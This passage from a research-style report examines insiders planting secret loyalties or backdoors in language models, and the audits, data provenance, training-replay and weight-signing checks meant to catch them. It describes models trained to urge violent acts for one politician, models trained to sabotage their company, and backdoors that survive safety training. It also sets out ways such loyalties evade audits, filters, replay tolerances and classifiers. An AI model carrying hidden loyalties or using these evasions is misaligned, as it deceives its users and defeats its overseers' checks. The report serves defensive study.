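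A fixed backdoor links one input to one output, and many detection methods search for that link. A model that decides for itself when and how to help its principal may have no such link. It might slant a policy summary in one conversation, leave a bug in another and do nothing unusual in the next thousand. But it must represent the principal internally and treat that person or organisation differently from others, which gives auditors something to test. Kwon and colleagues call this a "distinct but tractable defensive foothold".

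A general loyalty is probably also harder to plant, though people disagree about how much harder. A large model already contains information about who leads the major countries and what those leaders want, so the attacker only has to train it to act on that information. There is little direct evidence on whether the model would then pursue a leader's interests sensibly in situations the attacker never thought of. Researchers have so far mostly built loyalties close to the top left corner.

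### A loyalty that auditors could not find

The most direct test comes from Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They planted a loyalty to one politician in three versions of the open model Qwen 2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

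The loyalty worked in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate it, at all three model sizes. It appeared in at most one in 40 similar conversations without the activating condition, and in at most one in 100 about a different politician. Lamerton and Roger also planted a fixed backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model for comparison. The backdoor worked every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples, while the loyalty needed tens of thousands.

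Lamerton and Roger then audited the models using only their outputs. The five techniques were asking the model about its loyalties, writing the first words of its answer, writing the start of its private reasoning, having it continue a text outside the conversation format, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. They collected 30 responses per model with each technique at each of five levels of knowledge. They also ran 20 automated audits per model and level with Petri, an AI auditor that holds long conversations with a model. Untrained versions of Qwen went through the same tests as a baseline.

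| Level | What the auditor knows | Loyal models | Untrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the condition that activates this one | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician's name | 0% to 17%, depending on model and technique | 0% |
| 5 | The name and the condition | 40% to 50% in Petri's audits | 70% in Petri's audits of the smallest model |

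The figures for levels 1 to 4 are the share of responses that a person judged to reveal the loyalty. Petri did no better at those levels, and its scores for the loyal models were close to those for the untrained ones. The level 3 result is the most discouraging, because an auditor who knew what kind of user to imitate still found nothing without the politician's name.

At level 5 the auditor had all the facts but couldn't easily tell a loyal model from one without a planted loyalty, because even the smallest untrained model gave many loyal-looking answers when Petri pushed it towards extreme requests. Comparing results for different politicians helped. When Lamerton and Roger tried other names in the five simpler techniques, the 7-billion-weight model gave loyal-looking answers 18% of the time for the politician it was loyal to and 4% to 8% for four others.

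The samples are small enough that a technique that worked one time in twenty would still fail 30 times in a row about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). But all five techniques failed at all three of the lower levels on every model, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole result. It is less clear how far the result extends to the much larger models that companies now sell. A loyalty might be harder to detect in them, or their reasoning might reveal it.

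An auditor can also do better than the level 4 success rates suggest by asking more than once. Direct questions revealed the loyalty in 10% of the largest model's answers. At that rate, an auditor who asked 30 times would have about a 96% chance of getting at least one revealing answer (1 − 0.9³⁰). The untrained models gave no revealing answers. But Lamerton and Roger also trained three models on poisoned conversations heavily diluted with harmless ones. The loyalty still worked in 55.5% to 64.5% of the right conversations, but even an auditor who knew the politician's name saw it in at most one answer out of 30.

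### The training data gave it away

Lamerton and Roger had much more success when they looked at the training data. They drew 100 random conversations from each of the diluted sets and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was.

| Share of conversations that were poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, actually poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
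| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The monitor gave its top rating to between a third and a half of the poisoned conversations expected in each sample. That is enough, because an investigator who finds one real example can learn the politician's name from it and search for more. An auditor with access only to the model made no progress until someone supplied the name.

The difference between the two approaches would be smaller in practice. In each sample the monitor also gave its top rating to two harmless conversations, or about 2% of them. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce about 20,000 false alarms. An insider may poison a far smaller share of the data, in which case a random sample of 100 would probably contain no poisoned conversations. Lamerton and Roger also warn that an attacker may be able to write examples that look entirely innocent.

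Hughes, Xing and colleagues think that auditors should not count on having the training data. An attacker who knows the data will be checked can delete the poisoned examples after training, and an outside auditor may never see the data at all. Assuming no access is realistic for an outside auditor. Inside a company, it depends on whether the insider can erase the records, which the company can make harder.

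### Scanners for open-weight models

Auditors who have the weights can do more than ask questions. In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner for open-weight models, which are models that anyone can download. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), it relies on three signs of a backdoor:

- Backdoored models tend to repeat pieces of the data used to poison them, sometimes including the trigger, when given only the special markers that normally frame a conversation.
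- The trigger dominates the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which words influence the next one, and makes the answer unusually predictable.
- Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor.

The scanner collects text the model has memorised, picks out suspicious phrases, scores each by these signs and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. Running it doesn't require knowing what the backdoor does.

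The last sign makes the trigger far easier to guess. If the first four letters of a random twelve-letter trigger were enough, there would be only about 457,000 combinations to try, and the search could take less than a second instead of thousands of years.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoors that always produced the same response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For backdoors that produced insecure code, where the response varies, it reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one in ten would still have about a 25% chance of clearing all 13 (0.9¹³).

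Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses and may miss other kinds. An attacker could also train the model to ignore incomplete triggers, much as adversarial training accidentally did in *Sleeper Agents*.

Triggers based on meaning are harder still to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the idea that a backdoored model will leak its poisoned data, using a backdoor that responds to users obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts the model produced unprompted related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, would not have activated it. A secret loyalty that responds to a political situation would probably leak just as little.

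*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scanner that reads a model's weights without running the model. It found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When the attacker adapted to the scanner, it found no part of the trigger in any of 16 backdoors, and the adaptation did not make the backdoor less effective in the models where this was tested. An insider with access to their company's scanner could adapt in the same way.

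### Can auditors search without knowing what they are looking for?

Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted. They define a good backdoor as one that leaves the model's abilities and normal behaviour intact, since a damaged model would never reach customers. They give two reasons for their claim. First, a model contains countless harmless rules that work just like backdoors, such as replying in Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", so a search for such rules will mostly find harmless ones. Second, a good backdoor by definition leaves no trace until the trigger appears.

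They then gave the defender the attacker's objective and found that the search was still hard. They trained a few hundred backdoored models from six open models with 1 to 70 billion weights. In many of these, a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. Trying thousands of possible triggers often turned up the planted one, but also many others that worked about as well, so an auditor could not tell which one was planted. Two methods that built up a trigger step by step never found the right one. A third, which measured how sharply a word interfered with the weights responsible for refusals, found it 42% of the time.

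Their argument is convincing for a perfect backdoor but overstated for real ones. Microsoft's scanner had no information about the attackers' objectives and still caught most of the fixed backdoors, because training had left traces. Hughes and colleagues also saw traces in their poisoned models, whose scores on a truthfulness test changed by between -7.5 and +10 points. The researchers say it was easy to tell that something about the models was "weird". Someone who only needs to decide whether to trust a model could reject it on that evidence. But training without tampering also produces odd models, and a company that has spent heavily on training one would want to know more before rejecting it.

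### Are planted loyalties easier to catch than accidental misalignment?

Banerjee, who also wrote about AI integrity with Aarne, is more hopeful. He argues that defending against secret loyalties is strictly easier than defending against accidental misalignment, in which training gives a model aims that nobody chose. He gives five reasons, which vary widely in quality.

Banerjee argues that the set of plausible principals is small. An auditor can't list everything an accidentally misaligned model might want, but can list the people who might plant a loyalty. He counts roughly 25 high-priority principals, such as senior officials of major powers and heads of AI companies, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes technical staff with access to training. Lamerton and Roger's results partly support him, because their audits found something only when the name was supplied.

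But the auditor also has to guess the situation in which the loyalty appears. With 25 names, 100 possible situations and 20 conversations for each combination, an audit takes 50,000 conversations, which a large company could probably afford. With 2,000 names, it takes four million. Lamerton and Roger think searching every combination would be prohibitively expensive even for a fairly modest list. More importantly, nobody can list all the situations. A list of names also doesn't help if the model obeys whoever types a password, because the model then needs no information about who its principal is.

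Banerjee also points out that a loyalty planted at one company is unlikely to exist at another, so models from different companies can check one another. If Claude writes a program with a deliberate security flaw, a model from Google or OpenAI probably hasn't been trained to hide it. This applies Wheeler's idea of using a second compiler of separate origin. It should work well where one model can verify another's output, as with code or calculations. It works less well for policy advice, where models without planted loyalties often disagree and a slight bias would be hard to tell from an ordinary difference of opinion.

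The companies are not entirely independent, either. They train on much of the same public text, and a state could place agents in several of them. Banerjee accepts that the check fails if one actor compromises every company, or if one company gets so far ahead that no other model can judge its work. He thinks such a lead is more likely than not. A company may also be unwilling to show its most secret research to a competitor's model, although that is where a planted loyalty could do the most harm.

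Banerjee expects attackers to have automated AI researchers do the technical work, so defenders could concentrate on what people ask those systems to do. A person has to write such requests in ordinary language, which is far easier to inspect than a model's weights. Monitoring the requests is useful if the logs are complete and an honest monitor reads them. However, an insider could write the training examples himself, or disguise his requests as he would to get around a model's refusals. An executive could also prevent some conversations from being recorded. Banerjee's claim that defenders "only" need to monitor these conversations is therefore too strong.

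Another advantage, in Banerjee's view, is that defenders need to catch each principal only once. If a company traces a loyalty to a researcher, it can dismiss her and other companies can refuse to hire her, whereas accidental misalignment can come back in the next training run. This deterrent depends on what the attacker stands to lose. Banerjee and Aarne list criminal prosecution as the consequence for an insider, but only diplomatic repercussions and possible sanctions for a state, which can withstand those and recruit somebody else. Banerjee concedes that the argument is weaker for states.

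It also assumes that the company can tell who planted the loyalty. The principal is an obvious suspect, but an enemy of the chief executive could try to discredit him by planting a loyalty to him. A model might also come to favour the head of its own company by accident, which would give a guilty executive an excuse.

Banerjee's remaining reason is that defenders may be able to learn how to detect a loyalty from the method used to plant it. They could plant loyalties in test models the same way, study the traces and look for them in other models. He calls this a weak claim, meaning that it is possible rather than likely. In *AuditBench*, the tool that found more than 80% of habits planted in one way was little or no help with the hardest models, so defenders would have to guess the attacker's method correctly. The attacker has the easier task of adjusting a loyalty until the known tools miss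 it.

That ability to adapt is the main objection to the word "strictly". Accidental misalignment arises in training without anyone tailoring it to evade the auditors' methods, while an insider may have helped to write those methods. But the insider must also get the model to adopt exactly the intended aim, then check that it has done so without attracting attention. Nobody has measured whether this difficulty outweighs the advantage of being able to adapt.

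For now, a list of plausible principals may be more useful for searching the training data than for questioning the model. An auditor can search millions of documents for 2,000 names in an afternoon, then closely read the passages where a name appears unusually often or in an odd context. This search would miss examples that have been deleted or that convey a preference without naming anyone.

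## Checking training data, training runs and weights, 2024 to 2026

Searching the training data for a planted loyalty works only if the company still has all the data and can show that the model learned from nothing else. A company that can do this depends less on examining the finished model. It needs a trustworthy record of the data and ways to confirm that the training program used the data as described and that customers get the resulting weights. Software companies keep similar records for compiled programs, but a training run is far larger than a software build and harder to repeat.

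### How much poison a model needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. If that were true, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and planted a simple backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

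The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the backdoor. The largest models' training data came to 260 billion tokens (words and word fragments), of which the 250 documents made up about 420,000, or 0.00016%. If the attack had required 0.1% of the data, the attacker would have had to supply 260 million tokens.

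Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in post-training when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples they needed.

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, but a secret loyalty may need many more examples. The researchers also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training. When they planted a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

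*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) gives some evidence on how post-training affects a different kind of poison, public discussions written to make a model prefer one of two named entities. After training to follow instructions, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the shift, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The larger models' results are encouraging, but this kind of preference has no trigger, so it can appear in ordinary answers, where later training can correct it. By contrast, in *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors that stayed inactive during safety training persisted most in the largest models.

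Outsiders have already poisoned a commercial model. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which let users get round the model's safety training. Anthropic says attackers' main difficulty is getting their text into the training data at all, since someone who could guarantee that one web page was included could add more malicious text by making the page longer. Many insiders can easily add text to the training data.

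### What a filter would have to catch

Banerjee and Aarne calculate how good a filter would have to be. They imagine a model with 5 trillion weights and 20 training tokens per weight, which makes 100 trillion tokens. They assume that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each would be enough to plant a backdoor, and that the filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text. For enough poison to get through, the attacker must supply a thousand times as much:

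250 × 1,150 ÷ 0.001 ≈ 287 million tokens.

That is 0.00029% of the training data. If the filter removes only 99%, the attacker needs about 29 million tokens.

The calculation applies the 250-document result to a model almost 400 times as large as any that Souly and colleagues tested. It also uses shorter documents than theirs, which averaged 1,680 tokens. At that length, the attacker would need 420,000 tokens, which is still a tiny share of the training data.

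The most important assumption is that the filter never discards harmless text. If it discarded 0.1% of that text, the company would lose 100 billion harmless tokens, about 350 for every poisoned one. Staff searching the discarded text for an attack would find almost nothing but false alarms.

However, the calculation overstates the attacker's chances because it treats each document separately. If only one document in a thousand got past the filter, the attacker would have to publish about 250,000 of them. If they all contained the same strange phrase, a program that counted unusual phrases could find them as a group even if the filter missed some.

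An insider needs only the original 250 documents, because she can write them to pass the filter or add them after it has run. They would make up about 0.0000003% of the data, and a better filter would not help if she could bypass it.

### Poison that nobody can see

An insider is more likely than an outsider to poison post-training data, because most of it is private. Souly and colleagues also mention contractors, who write many of the examples and whose firms an attacker could infiltrate. The defender benefits because these datasets are smaller than pretraining datasets, which nobody could read in full. Ten people spending a minute on each example could read 100,000 in about a month. A careful reader has a fair chance of noticing a trigger in plain text.

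However, Banerjee and Aarne cite several attacks in which the training data doesn't look suspicious. In one, called Phantom Transfer, an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In another, the model inferred both the trigger and the bad behaviour from related examples, and neither appeared in the data.

A third method, *subliminal learning*, uses training text written by another model. In the best-known demonstration, researchers gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect occurs only if both models come from the same base model, probably because the lists carry traces of the first model's weights that influence only closely related models.

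Nobody could detect the preference for owls by reading the numbers, but a developer with a record of which model wrote them could at least identify the risk. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers keep such a record for all synthetic data and take special care with text from the model being trained or its close relatives. This advice is inconvenient for a company like Anthropic, which uses its own Claude models to generate training data.

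### Recording where the data came from

A full provenance record would include the web address and date of each document, the model that wrote each synthetic example, and every filter or edit applied. Banerjee and Aarne suggest storing the data on drives that prevent files from being changed once written, requiring two people to approve any change to a dataset, and keeping copies in several places. They also suggest that the company periodically hash the stored files again. If someone later finds a poisoned example, investigators could see how it got in and what else came from the same source.

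A company can protect the record with a *hash tree*. It hashes each batch of data, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash is left. Changing a single word in any batch changes the top hash. If the company signs the top hash and gives a copy to an outsider, an employee cannot rewrite the record without detection. A hash tree also lets an auditor check one batch without seeing the rest. With a million batches, this takes about 20 other hashes, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

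Forethought considers this kind of tracking part of the strongest plan against secret loyalties, together with auditing models and preventing anyone from swapping them. It expects audits and swap prevention to be insufficient in the long run without data tracking. It also thinks companies will probably have tamper-proof tracking by the time data poisoning could be catastrophic, because AI will have made the engineering much faster. This is optimistic, because the AI agents that built the tracking system would be insiders by then, and records that start late would not cover what went into the older models that wrote some of the new training data.

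Even a perfect record of the stored data does not prove that the training program used that data. Earlier research on image classifiers showed that a few lines of code can alter examples in the computer's memory and leave the stored files untouched.

### Replaying a training run

The obvious way to check a training run is to repeat it, but that doubles the cost. A cheaper method is to repeat randomly chosen parts. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, described an early version for Germany's federal cybersecurity agency. In outline, it works like this:

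1. The company hashes the data, the training code, the settings, the order of the batches and the random seeds, which are the numbers from which the program derives its random choices. It signs the result, ideally before training starts.
2. During training, the company saves the weights at regular intervals and hashes each of these checkpoints. The stretch between two checkpoints is a segment.
3. After training, an auditor picks some segments at random. Nobody must be able to predict which ones, or an insider would make her changes elsewhere.
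4. For each of these segments, the auditor loads the checkpoint at the start, trains on the declared data, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.

A toy model with one weight shows what the auditor would see. Suppose the weight starts at 16 and each training segment moves it halfway towards the number in that segment's data. The declared numbers for the four segments are 32, 8, 0 and 24, but in the third segment an insider secretly trains on 48 instead of 0.

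| Segment | Declared data | Data really used | Saved checkpoint | Auditor's replay | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 32 | 24 | 24 | Yes |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | 48 | 32 | 8 | No |
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 28 | 28 | Yes |

Without the change, the run would have ended at 16 instead of 28. The fourth segment still passes because the auditor replays it from the saved checkpoint of 32, which is already wrong. The auditor can detect the change only by replaying the third segment.

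### The odds of catching a change

Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments and an auditor replays 50 of them, using about 5% of the compute that the training took. If an insider altered one segment, the auditor has a 5% chance of replaying it. If the insider altered 20, the chance of replaying at least one is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), and the auditor would have to replay about 140 segments to raise it to 95%. With only one altered segment, a 95% chance would require replaying 950.

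An insider may need to poison only one segment. If training for the 13-billion-weight models in the poisoning study had been split into 1,000 segments, each would have contained 260 million tokens, and all 250 poisoned documents would have fitted into one segment, making up 0.16% of its text. Souly and colleagues poisoned data throughout training in that experiment, but they also planted their German-switching backdoor in an existing model within a few hundred training steps. An insider would probably choose a late segment so that less clean training would follow. Auditors should therefore always replay the last few segments as well as a random selection.

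Berghoff also warns that an insider could lie about how much training took place. The record might show an ordinary segment of 1,000 steps when the insider had run many more on poisoned data. Auditors could prioritise segments in which the weights moved unusually far, but the insider could falsify neighbouring checkpoints to make the movement look smooth. Doing so would create more segments that could fail a replay.

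### Why the replay does not match exactly

The toy model gives the same answer every time, but real training usually does not. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. If a computer keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding 0.4 again still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. AI processors divide long sums between thousands of small units, and the order of addition can vary from one run to the next. Each difference is tiny, but every later training step builds on it.

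Even an honest replay will usually have a different hash. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, therefore accept a replay if it ends close enough to the saved checkpoint. If W is the saved checkpoint and W′ the replayed one, the rule is

distance(W, W′) ≤ δ,

where δ is a tolerance that the auditor sets to allow for ordinary rounding noise. If it is too small, honest runs fail, and if it is too large, an insider can hide changes within it.

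Jia and colleagues designed their method to settle who owns a model. The real owner has the checkpoints from training, and they argued that a thief would have to do at least as much computing to forge them. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) challenged this argument. The method is also poorly suited to catching insiders, who are not trying to save computing power and may be able to use the company's processors. To save money, Jia and colleagues replay only the segments in which the weights changed most. An insider who knew this rule could keep her changes small, which is why Berghoff's insistence on unpredictable choices matters.

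Another weakness is that different data can change a model's weights in nearly the same way. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how someone could use this to replace the data named in a training record. An insider could train on poisoned data, then search for innocent examples with a similar effect and record those instead. Replaying the recorded training would still produce weights within the tolerance.

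### Cheaper checks and exact replays

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, prevent this forgery by making the trainer fix the starting weights and the order of the data in advance, so that someone who later substitutes innocent examples can't choose where each one goes. The insider must not choose the seed that determines the order either, because she could try many seeds until one suited her.

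Choi and colleagues also found a test that auditors can apply to every segment. A model predicts text slightly better just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. Suppose a model's average error is 3.0 on text it has never seen and 2.9 on the text that the record lists for the latest segment. The gap of 0.1 suggests that the model trained on that text. If there is no gap, the record is probably false. The auditor needs only a small sample from each segment, and the checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computing needed for the training run.

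The test worked on GPT-2 and on models with up to a billion weights, and the effect was clearer in the larger ones. But Choi and colleagues concede that any check that uses much less compute than a full rerun is almost certain to miss a change to a few data points. They were thinking of companies that lie to regulators about a substantial part of their data, and their method would miss a change as small as an insider's 250 documents.

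Exact replays of a training run would remove the need to tolerate small differences, which can conceal deliberate changes. A company can get closer to an exact replay by fixing the order of additions and using the same processors and software each time, though the operations that guarantee a fixed order are often slower. In 2024 Srivastava, Arora and Boneh obtained identical weights on three different types of Nvidia processor. They calculated with more digits than they needed, rounded the results, and recorded which way to round in borderline cases. Their largest model had 117 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a leading commercial model. Large training runs are also harder to replay because processors break down and engineers divide the work differently when they restart.

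Storage adds to the cost. A model with 5 trillion weights takes up about 10 terabytes at two bytes per weight, so 1,000 checkpoints would need 10 petabytes, which a large company could afford. Saving the weights after each of a million steps would take 1,000 times as much space. An exact replay also needs the running averages that the training program keeps for each weight, which often take more space than the weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists two problems as unsolved: how to reduce the cost of these methods for large models and how to make them resistant to deliberate cheating.

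### Training runs that nobody declared

Replay checks only the recorded training run. An insider could use the company's processors for a second, unrecorded run and replace the approved model with the result.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed a way to find hidden training runs. At random times, AI processors would save a hash of the weights they held in memory, and the company would have to show which declared run each hash came from. Inspectors would visit a random sample of processors to read the hashes and look for tampering. The times must be random because anyone who knew them could hide a run by loading weights from a declared one just before each hash was saved.

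The proposal was meant to help governments enforce rules on very large training runs, and it works best for those. Inspectors of a company with 100,000 processors would need to examine about 60 a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run around 400 times the size of GPT-3's within a month of its end. For a run the size of GPT-3's, they would need to examine about 24,300 a year. An insider who retrained a finished model on a few thousand examples would use far less computing than either run, so inspecting a sample of processors would almost certainly miss her. The company could collect the hashes from all its own processors, but it would then have to trust whoever wrote the software that records them. Shavit acknowledges that a backdoor in that software could switch the recording off.

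### What a perfect replay lets through

If the insider in the toy example had put 48 in the declared data, every segment would have matched. Berghoff therefore recommends separate checks for poisoned data.

Replay therefore protects most against insiders who can interfere with a run but cannot change what the company declares, which might include an engineer who maintains the computers. It protects less against a researcher who chooses the data, because she can get poisoned examples approved as part of the official dataset. The record mainly serves to deter her, since it preserves those examples and the name of the person who added them, and a later investigation may find both.

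An insider could also plant a backdoor through the starting weights, which is a less obvious route. Jia and colleagues use a statistical test to check that the trainer drew these weights at random. Weights carrying the undetectable backdoors described in 2022 would pass such a test, so it is safer for several teams to generate the random seed for the weights together.

Later stages of training start from existing weights rather than random ones. Jia and colleagues require a separate proof for each stage, which creates a chain back to the random start. Each added stage raises the chance of a false alarm. If a genuine record passes 95% of the time at each of three stages, all three will pass only about 86% of the time, and someone will have to investigate the other 14%.

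### Signing the weights and checking what customers get

After a stage of training, the company can hash the weights and sign the hash with a private key. The program that loads the model for customers can then refuse any file without a valid signature. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing checkpoints throughout development to defend against swaps. Before release, they would also require several people to approve the model and someone independent to confirm that it matches the approved checkpoint.

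Companies often round a model's weights to fewer digits to make it cheaper to run, so the served file has a different hash from the signed file even when nobody has tampered with it. This conversion is much easier to repeat exactly than training, so a second team can do it on a separate computer and check that the hashes match, as volunteers do with reproducible builds.

A signature check when the model is loaded does not stop someone from changing the weights in memory later, so Banerjee and Aarne want companies to keep checking the hash of the running model, ideally through a channel that the hardware enforces. Without such a channel, an administrator who controls the server could make it report the approved hash while it ran another model. Even with one, someone with unlimited physical access to the processor can usually defeat its protections, though this tends to leave damage that Shavit's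 inspections would look for. The signature should also cover the system prompt, because a changed prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor.

A company can also send the same questions to the served model and to a protected copy of the approved one. This would expose a crude swap, but rounding differences can make even identical models give different answers. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab removed these differences for one model, but answering a set of requests then took 42 seconds instead of 26. Even without rounding differences, two models could agree on every test question and differ only when a trigger appeared.

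None of these checks helps if the weights were already corrupt when the company signed them. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that small edits to a model's weights can plant a backdoor. If an insider makes such an edit before the company signs the weights, the signature will still be valid.

*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that AI agents can find suspicious edits of this kind, but that reliable detection requires the original weights for comparison. Microsoft advises organisations to compare every checkpoint with the model it supposedly came from, before release and after each update. A company that trains its own models can do this for all its saved checkpoints, with far less computation than replaying the training between them. It should finish these comparisons and replay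 the last segments of training before it signs anything, and the people who can edit the weights should not hold the signing key.

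## Checking the safeguards themselves, 2025 to 2026

Even if the people who edit the weights have no access to the signing key, the software that handles the key can still expose it. In March 2026 attackers compromised two programs that AI developers relied on, including a security tool.

Many companies use Trivy, a free scanner, to check each new version of their software for known security flaws. *When the Security Scanner Became the Weapon* (Hartman and Johnson, 2026) describes how a group called TeamPCP took over an account belonging to Trivy's maker, Aqua Security. On 19 March the group replaced the scanner with code that stole passwords and keys from the machines it ran on. According to GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), users were exposed for about three hours through the scanner itself and about twelve hours through the component that runs it automatically.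 Aqua Security reported that the attackers got back into its systems after its first attempt to shut them out.

The companies that scanned every build were the most exposed. One of them develops LiteLLM, a program that many organisations use to send requests to AI models and that stores their access keys. The attackers stole a publishing key during one of the company's Trivy scans and used it to release a compromised version of LiteLLM five days later.

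Many build systems fetch Trivy's automatic component by a version label, and the attackers pointed 76 of its 77 labels at their own code. A build system that fetched the component by a specific hash would have continued to get the old code.

### Data filters and safety classifiers

Besides exempting one website from a data filter, the staff who maintain it can weaken the filter itself. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish between replacing it with a less accurate one and degrading it while colleagues are still developing it. Many filters are trained models, so an insider could poison the filter's training data first and then the main model's.

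Testing a filter with known-bad samples will show if it has become worse in general. To find an exemption, the tester has to vary whatever the exemption might depend on. If the data comes from 10,000 websites, she can copy the data, add a bad sample to the pages from each site, and run the filter on the copy. If a site is exempt, its sample will get through. This fails if the exemption depends on a phrase instead of a site, because nobody can try every phrase. The person who maintains the filter also must not know what the samples are.

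A second team could rebuild the filter from its reviewed source code and training data, then run the original and the rebuilt filter on the same raw text. If neither has been tampered with, they should discard the same documents, or nearly the same ones if the filter is a trained model. If the insider got her exemption into the reviewed code, both filters will have it and the comparison won't reveal it. Diverse double-compiling has the same limit. To find such an exemption, the second team would have to write its own filter and study the documents on which the two disagree. That takes far more work, because two separately written filters will disagree about many documents even if nobody has tampered with either.

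Safety classifiers can have hidden exemptions too. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, found that a few dozen altered training examples can be enough to create one. The researchers, Anthropic staff and fellows, suggest that companies restrict access to the classifier's training data. They tested their classifiers on fixed sets of attacks, so people who adapt their attacks as they go might have noticed a weakness the researchers missed. They did not test whether a full review of the data or an automated search would catch the tampering, leaving that to later work.

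Restricting access reduces the number of suspects, but someone still has to edit the data. As a further check, another team could train a second classifier on its own examples and run it on the same conversations. If somebody used the exemption, the second classifier would block a request that the first let through. Staff would learn of the exemption only then, and would have to distinguish that request from the many cases where the classifiers disagree for other reasons.

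### Audit tools, logs and signing keys

Whoever maintains an audit tool, or trained the model that runs it, could make it overlook one kind of fault. In January 2026 Anthropic tested its pre-release model audit. Researchers trained some models to sabotage the company openly, and a person working with an automated auditing agent identified three saboteurs without flagging two harmless models. This is reassuring about open sabotage, but the sample is tiny. An audit that missed 30% of saboteurs would still catch three in a row about a third of the time (0.7³).

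A tool that had lost its general ability to find saboteurs would probably fail such a test. But a tool altered to protect a single principal could pass, unless one of the test models served that principal. Testers could therefore use models loyal to a range of people, including the company's executives and the staff who maintain the tool. They could also mix these models with real release candidates, so that the auditors do not know when they are being tested.

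Administrators can delete entries from a log or stop it from recording. If every entry goes immediately to a copy outside the company, comparing the two will reveal later deletions, but not events that were never logged. The accidental failure in which one switch disabled both a classifier and its logs left this second kind of gap. To detect such gaps, a second team could, at random times, try something harmless but forbidden, such as opening a protected file, and check that each attempt appears in the outside copy.

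A signing key is at risk from every person and program that can use it. On 31 March 2026, an automated job that signs OpenAI's Mac applications downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a widely used code library. The job had access to the certificate that assures users a program comes from OpenAI. *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malicious code probably did not steal the certificate, partly because of the order in which the job's steps ran. OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway. The cause was again the use of a movable label instead of a hash, along with a setting that accepted new packages as soon as they came out.

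OpenAI checked its published applications for unauthorised changes and reviewed every *notarisation* (Apple's clearance of a Mac program) that involved the old certificate. It found no unexpected notarisations. Someone who steals a signing key can sign a program on their own computer without leaving a trace at the company that owns the key, so a record kept by another organisation is especially useful. An AI company could do something similar for its models. Its serving system would accept signed weights only if an outsider had also listed them, and the company would regularly compare that list with its approved releases.

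### Does the checking ever end?

If every safeguard needs a checker and every checker needs another, it may seem that checking can never give any assurance. A simple model with invented numbers, meant only as an illustration, suggests that this is too pessimistic. Suppose that an honest check misses 10% of attacks. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that someone has compromised the tool it relies on, in which case it misses all of them. The chance that an attack gets through is then

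0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5%.

The benefit of a second check depends on what it shares with the first.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance that an attack gets through |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 | 14.5% |
| Two checks that share nothing | 0.145 × 0.145 | 2.1% |
| Two checks that use the same tool | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10² | 6.0% |
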